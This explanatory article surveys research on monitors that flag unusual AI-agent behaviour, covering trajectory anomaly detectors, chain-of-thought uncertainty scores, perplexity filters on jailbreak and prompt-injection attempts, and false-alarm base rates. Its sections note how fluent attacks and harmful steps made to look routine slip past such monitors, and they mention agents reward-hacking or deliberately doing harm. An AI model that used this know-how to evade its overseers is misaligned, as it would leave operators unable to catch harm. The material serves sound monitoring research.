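Text detectors flag writing that is too predictable, while monitors that judge AI agents by typicality mostly flag steps that are too unusual. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to search a database or send an email, often with nobody watching each step. Its operator can record what it does and compare each new run with earlier runs that went well, hoping that mistakes and actions prompted by an attacker will stand out.

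Many monitors don't measure how usual an agent's behavior is. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI has a model review the work of its internal coding agents and flag actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors that search an agent's written reasoning for stated intentions such as "Let's hack". Such a monitor could flag that sentence even if the agent wrote it in every run.

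### How a monitor learns what is normal

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent normally looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then calls a tool for each relevant department. The system uses past runs to determine which tools must come first and which can come in either order. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, for instance, can be sent to either orthopaedics or psychiatry first.

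Each new run then goes through two checks. It fails the structural check if the agent picks a department before analysing the symptoms. It fails the semantic check if the agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if earlier runs used the same sequence of tools.

Other monitors use probabilities. *CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that answers questions about drug interactions. In its baseline period, 96% of its answers were cautious, for instance citing a source or suggesting review by a clinician. The other 4% were confident and had no source. By the formula for a token's surprise, a cautious answer carries 0.06 bits and a confident one 4.6 bits. *CENTRY* notes that a surprising answer isn't necessarily harmful. Even if the system keeps behaving as it did in the baseline period, one answer in 25 will be confident and unsourced.

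A monitor can also measure distance from normal runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, record an agent's activations, the numbers inside its neural network, just before each step. From successful runs they compute the average μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers. The score of a step with activations h is

score = √( (1/d) × Σ ((h − μ) / σ)² ).

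If there were only two numbers, one 1 standard deviation from its average and the other 3, the step would score √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.2. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step.

"Normal" here means successful, not common. The agent in the main test, a small Llama model handling customer-service requests, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so a monitor trained on all its runs would have learned mostly from failures.

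### Trajectory Guard

Researchers often report a monitor's performance as F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous runs that the monitor flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a perfect monitor scores 1. TraceAegis scored 0.93 and 0.96 on two sets of runs, each with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones.

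*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tried three standard outlier-detection methods that convert each step of a run into an embedding and average the embeddings. Their F1 scores were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of them did worse than flagging every run in the test, which would have scored about 0.63. Averaging makes a strange step harder to detect, because replacing one step in ten moves the average by only a tenth of the difference between the old step and the new one.

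Trajectory Guard instead processes the steps in order. It was trained on 5,752 good runs to do two things. The first was to compress a run into 128 numbers and reconstruct the steps from them. A badly ordered run should be hard to reconstruct, because few of the training runs resemble it. (AEROBLADE also uses reconstruction error, but it flags images that are too easy to reconstruct.) The second was to place each run's summary close to a summary of its own task and far from those of other tasks, so that a sensible plan for the wrong task also stands out.

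Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one collection of runs and 0.94 on another. In a separate comparison, training it with only one of its two goals lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.82 or 0.75, depending on which goal was used. Language models that read the runs and judged them did about as well or somewhat worse. The best, Gemini Flash 1.5, scored 0.95 on the two collections together, but it took about 600 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard.

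The reported precision and recall imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of the good runs. Nearly half of the runs in this test were anomalous, so these false alarms hardly lowered F1. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, the same monitor would have a precision of about 15% and an F1 of about 0.26.

### TrajAD and artificial anomalies

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the agent counterpart of the trained text detectors. It learns from labelled examples of good and bad runs and doesn't compute a typicality score. To make each bad example, the researchers took a good run, altered a step and had a language model write the rest. Some alterations introduced a wrong action or a flaw in the reasoning. Others added a pointless loop, or made the agent carry on after the task had become impossible or was already finished. This produced 31,742 altered runs, each paired with its original.

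They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to classify the runs and find the faulty step. Its macro-F1 rose from 70.4% before the training to 81.8% after it. It correctly identified the step and what was wrong with it in 53.8% of cases, while every untrained model scored below 10%. The researchers also tried leaving embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space, out of the training. The model still detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well as with the full training (83.1% against 83.8%), but it was worse at locating them (38.3% against 52.5%).

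Both studies calculated their F1 scores on artificial anomalies, so the scores are limited evidence of how well the methods would detect real ones. For Trajectory Guard, GPT-5 inserted one to three steps that were meant to be inconsistent with the rest of the run. In a telecoms example, the agent checks roaming charges and upgrades a phone, then searches for new applications to download. A real agent's mistake may fit the rest of the run much better, and an attacker has a reason to make harmful steps fit too.

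Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and also tested the monitor on two outside collections. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. But neither collection provided normal runs, so these tests don't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm, and a monitor that flagged every run would have caught 100%.

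In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the altered step. The verifier may therefore have learned to recognise that model's style as well as the errors, much as the Czech text detector learned to rely on non-breaking spaces. Human reviewers checked 500 examples and agreed with 96.2% of the anomaly-type labels and 94.5% of the location labels. This agreement supports the labels, but it doesn't show that agents make these mistakes in practice.

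An error can also be located by guessing where in a run it is likely to be. In early tests for TrajAD, models could score about 71.5% on finding the faulty step, but they often guessed its number without identifying what was wrong, so the researchers adopted a stricter measure. Naagarajan and Streif found that on several sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

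Real and synthetic errors may also differ in predictability. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares 278 passages with real human math errors to 328 with synthetic ones, partly by how predictable each step is to a language model. It interprets low predictability as a sign of "jumpy" human logic. Researchers testing agent monitors could similarly check whether inserted mistakes are as surprising as the ones agents make themselves.

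### Whether surprising reasoning is bad reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An operator with access to the token probabilities can score this text as a detector scores an essay. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does so with a formula much like Fast-DetectGPT's, except that surprising tokens get high scores.

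That study treats very surprising tokens as a good sign because it counts them as the discovery of a clue. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, includes a method that treats high perplexity in a step of medical reasoning as a possible sign of a factual error. Both interpretations are plausible, so a monitor needs evidence about which one holds for its task.

Some evidence links uncertainty to mistakes. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) summarises studies in which chains of thought were more likely to reach a correct answer if their entropy fell along the way. *InfoDensity* (2026) also found that correct chains ended with lower entropy on average, but that the change at a single step was too noisy to identify errors reliably. The clue scores in *Mean-Field Dynamics* similarly look random in a single chain and show regularities only when averaged over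 many, whereas a monitor usually has to judge one chain at a time.

Predictability sometimes gives no sign of whether reasoning is faulty. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) tested perplexity and three related scores as error detectors. On a set of true-or-false questions, none of the four found any errors with any of three models, giving an F1 of 0. The probabilities for right and wrong answers were so similar that the threshold that worked best on the tuning data labeled every chain of reasoning correct.

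The words at the uncertain points help explain these results. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain often included "wait", "check" and "hold", which a model writes when it goes back over its work. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found exploratory wording such as "consider" and "instead" at high-entropy points in both right and wrong answers. Words that announce a conclusion, such as "finally" and "confirm", were more common at low-entropy points in wrong answers. A monitor that flags uncertainty could therefore flag a model for checking its work and miss a confident mistake.

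*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) came to a similar view from individual examples in competition mathematics. Entropy varied widely in both correct and incorrect chains of reasoning. Words like "wait" sometimes appeared more often in the correct chains, and the incorrect ones could be shorter. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) also notes that an incorrect chain reads as fluently as a correct one.

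All of these studies concern wrong answers, not harmful plans. No study seems to have directly tested whether unusually surprising or unusually predictable reasoning reveals an agent that is deliberately doing harm. The results on wrong answers give little reason to expect a reliable signal, because a model can describe a harmful plan in ordinary sentences.

### Perplexity filters on prompts

The effect of perplexity filters is better documented for the text that goes into a model. Attackers can use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The early programs produced gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that blocks any prompt above a perplexity threshold. The filter caught at least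 99% of these attacks on five open models.

The filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary prompts. A stricter version, which checks every stretch of ten tokens separately, flagged 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the reference model. The stricter version flagged 2.5% with one model and 16.2% with another. Jain and colleagues call losing one ordinary request in ten "untenable", and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

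They had set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of them through. It checked for signs of a particular attack and could not detect whether a request was harmful.

Google found the same limit when testing defences for its Gemini models against instructions hidden in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter with a 1% false alarm rate caught 75% of the gibberish attacks on one version of Gemini 1.5 and 68.75% on another. It caught none of the attacks written in readable language. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity, so the filter might often flag people who include them.

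Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a harder test. They chose ordinary prompts with about the same range of perplexity as the more fluent attacks. As intended, overall perplexity was then useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models. Their own detector looks for a lasting rise in entropy. It measures how far the entropy at each token, Z, lies above a baseline taken from the operator's fixed instructions, and keeps a running total:

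W = max(0, previous W + Z).

Suppose the values of Z are 0.4, −0.9, 1.5, −2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The total goes 0.4, 0, 1.5, 0, 1.0, 1.8, 3.0, 3.9. The isolated value of 1.5 raises the total only until the next token, while the four moderate values at the end add up. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector would raise an alarm at the last token.

This method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using it as a first stage to select prompts for a safety model to check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, this cut calls to the safety model by 34% to 42%, depending on the version, with about the same F1 as sending it every prompt.

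### Unusual work that is sound

Text detectors are most likely to mistake a person's writing for machine output when it is formulaic, whereas agent monitors that flag unusual behaviour can wrongly flag legitimate work because it is uncommon, such as a rare request or an original solution.

Length alone can make a sound run look unusual. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps but 0.87 on runs of more than ten, where its precision fell. Advani attributes this to the summary's fixed size of 128 numbers, which can't represent a long run as well as a short one. The monitor therefore reconstructs long runs poorly even when every step is valid. It would then be more likely to flag an agent's longer jobs, which are also the hardest for people to follow step by step.

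Better reasoning can also be less usual. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that trace part of the gain from reinforcement learning to the points where a model departs furthest from its earlier version. The paper also mentions that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solves a set of puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented. A monitor trained on ordinary English reasoning would probably score the shorthand as very surprising, whether or not the plan was good. People would also find the shorthand hard to check, which may be a reason to look closer, but surprise alone isn't evidence of harm.

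### Harm made of ordinary steps

A text detector misses machine writing that is as surprising as a person's. Similarly, a monitor that flags unusual steps can miss a harmful or failed run that has none.

Most failures in the customer-service test by Naagarajan and Streif were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and often passed the customer politely to a human. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained an action that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. Their monitor still ranked failed runs above successful ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but counting the steps in each run gave 0.716. On failures where no tool returned an error message, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.624.

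False information can look ordinary as well. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, altered one tool result in each of a series of retail customer-service runs and measured how surprising it was to the model, both on its own and in the context of the conversation. Error messages stood out in all 53 cases. A false payment number usually stood out in context, especially if the right number had appeared earlier. A false order status didn't, as its surprise in context relative to its surprise on its own rose in only 26 of 46 cases.

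The false status nevertheless affected the agent's actions more. Where the agent had been at least slightly uncertain about its next action, the false status changed the most likely action in 6 of 20 cases, and the false payment number did so in none of 16. Some of these errors pushed the agent towards altering records instead of only reading them. For an operator, surprise is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a piece of information can do.

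People disguise machine writing by adding noise, but to get past a monitor of this kind, they have to do the opposite and make each step look routine. The fluent attacks on prompt filters already take this approach.

### When the norm changes

A text detector can go wrong when its reference model differs from the model that wrote the text. The same problem arises for agent monitors whenever the operator changes the agent. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 language models by the probabilities they gave to actions in the same recorded runs, and found that agents with similar success rates could follow different sequences of actions. An operator who replaces one good agent with another may therefore get many alarms even though quality hasn't fallen.

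Further training can also shift the norm. Jiao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then measured how unpredictable its reasoning was under the original version. The average was 0.129 nats (units of surprise in natural logarithms) per token. When they instead had the original version write part of each solution during training, the average was 0.118, and the new model solved about as many problems by itself. The difference is small, but it suggests that developers can limit how far a model's reasoning drifts from a fixed reference without reducing the model's ability. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) instead measures drift by how well other models can follow the reasoning.

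A monitor's accuracy can depend even on which model the agent is talking to. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in the role of the customer in Naagarajan and Streif's test, the AUROC of a monitor based on the text of the run fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of a monitor based on the agent's activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. But the activation-based monitor needs new reference runs for each kind of task and each new agent.

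Updating the norm has its own risk. New runs can add to the relationships between tools that TraceAegis has found, but they can't remove any. If a bad pattern of tool use gets into the runs labelled normal, the structural check will keep accepting it until someone rebuilds the profile.

### A thousand false alarms

Base rates matter even more for agents than for essays, because an agent can take a huge number of steps and very few may be harmful. Suppose that a company's agents take 1,000,000 steps, 10 of them harmful, and that a monitor catches all 10:

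| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for any monitor described here, reviewers would have to check about 1,010 steps to find the 10 harmful ones. At five minutes each, that would take 84 hours.

Flagging whole runs reduces the number of cases but doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If each run has 50 steps and the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step produces at least one false alarm in 4.9% of harmless runs. As with flags on a student's essays, the errors will probably cluster, here in runs with unusual tasks.

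Naagarajan and Streif calculated how often their own monitor's alarms would be correct at a false alarm rate of 10% per run. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of the alarms are correct, and if 1% fail, 6% are. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace it. If reviewers have time for only 100 of the 1,010 flagged steps, picking them at random would turn up one harmful step on average. Starting with the highest scores would find more only if the harmful steps tend to score higher than the merely unusual ones.

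### What an operator knows that a teacher doesn't

One advantage an operator has over someone checking an essay is access to the agent's own probabilities, so the operator doesn't have to guess which model produced the work. When an agent picks directly from a fixed list of actions, the operator can read the probability of each, as Xu, Pedersen and colleagues did for 17 possible actions.

An action's probability is harder to judge when the agent reasons before it acts. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) points out that many different chains of thought can lead to the same action, so the action's probability is an average over all of them. Suppose that one chain in ten leads an agent to delete a file with a probability of 95%, and the other nine with a probability of 1%. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. An operator who sees only the chain that makes deletion likely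 would think that deletion was almost certain before the agent began reasoning.

An operator can use an agent's own probabilities to find a rare slip, but not a harmful habit. The average surprise of a model's long texts matches what its own probabilities predict, and the same holds for its actions. If an agent takes a harmful step nine times out of ten in a given situation, that step carries only 0.15 bits of surprise under those probabilities. To find a habit, the operator needs a separate reference, such as a set of approved runs or an earlier model that didn't have the habit.

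The operator also knows what the agent was supposed to do, so a monitor can check the agent's actions against the request. The text detector misjudged the capybara passage because it didn't have the request. Google tested a classifier that reads the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the email that may contain an attack. If the user asked for a summary and the agent is about to send an email, the mismatch is plain. The classifier was the strongest defence in Google's main tests, even when the attackers adapted to it. But if the user asked the agent to forward work emails and a hidden instruction makes it forward them to the attacker, that action might still look plausible.

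Often the operator can check the result as well. In the customer-service tests, the final state of the database shows whether the agent did its job, however unusual its steps were. Naagarajan and Streif could also replay a failed run to find the first action after which success was impossible, but they needed to know the correct actions in advance, and operators often don't. Checking the result is also too late if the agent has already sent out private data.

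A false alarm about an agent usually leads to a review, while a false accusation can make a student lose a grade or a writer lose a client. TrajAD proposes that when its verifier finds an anomaly, the agent should go back to the step before it and try again. This takes little effort if the earlier steps are easy to undo. A false alarm from a prompt filter, however, affects the person who wrote the prompt. Someone whose question contains code, or is in a language that the reference model handles poorly, may get a refusal without learning why. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore recommend checking false alarm rates separately for different languages and subjects.
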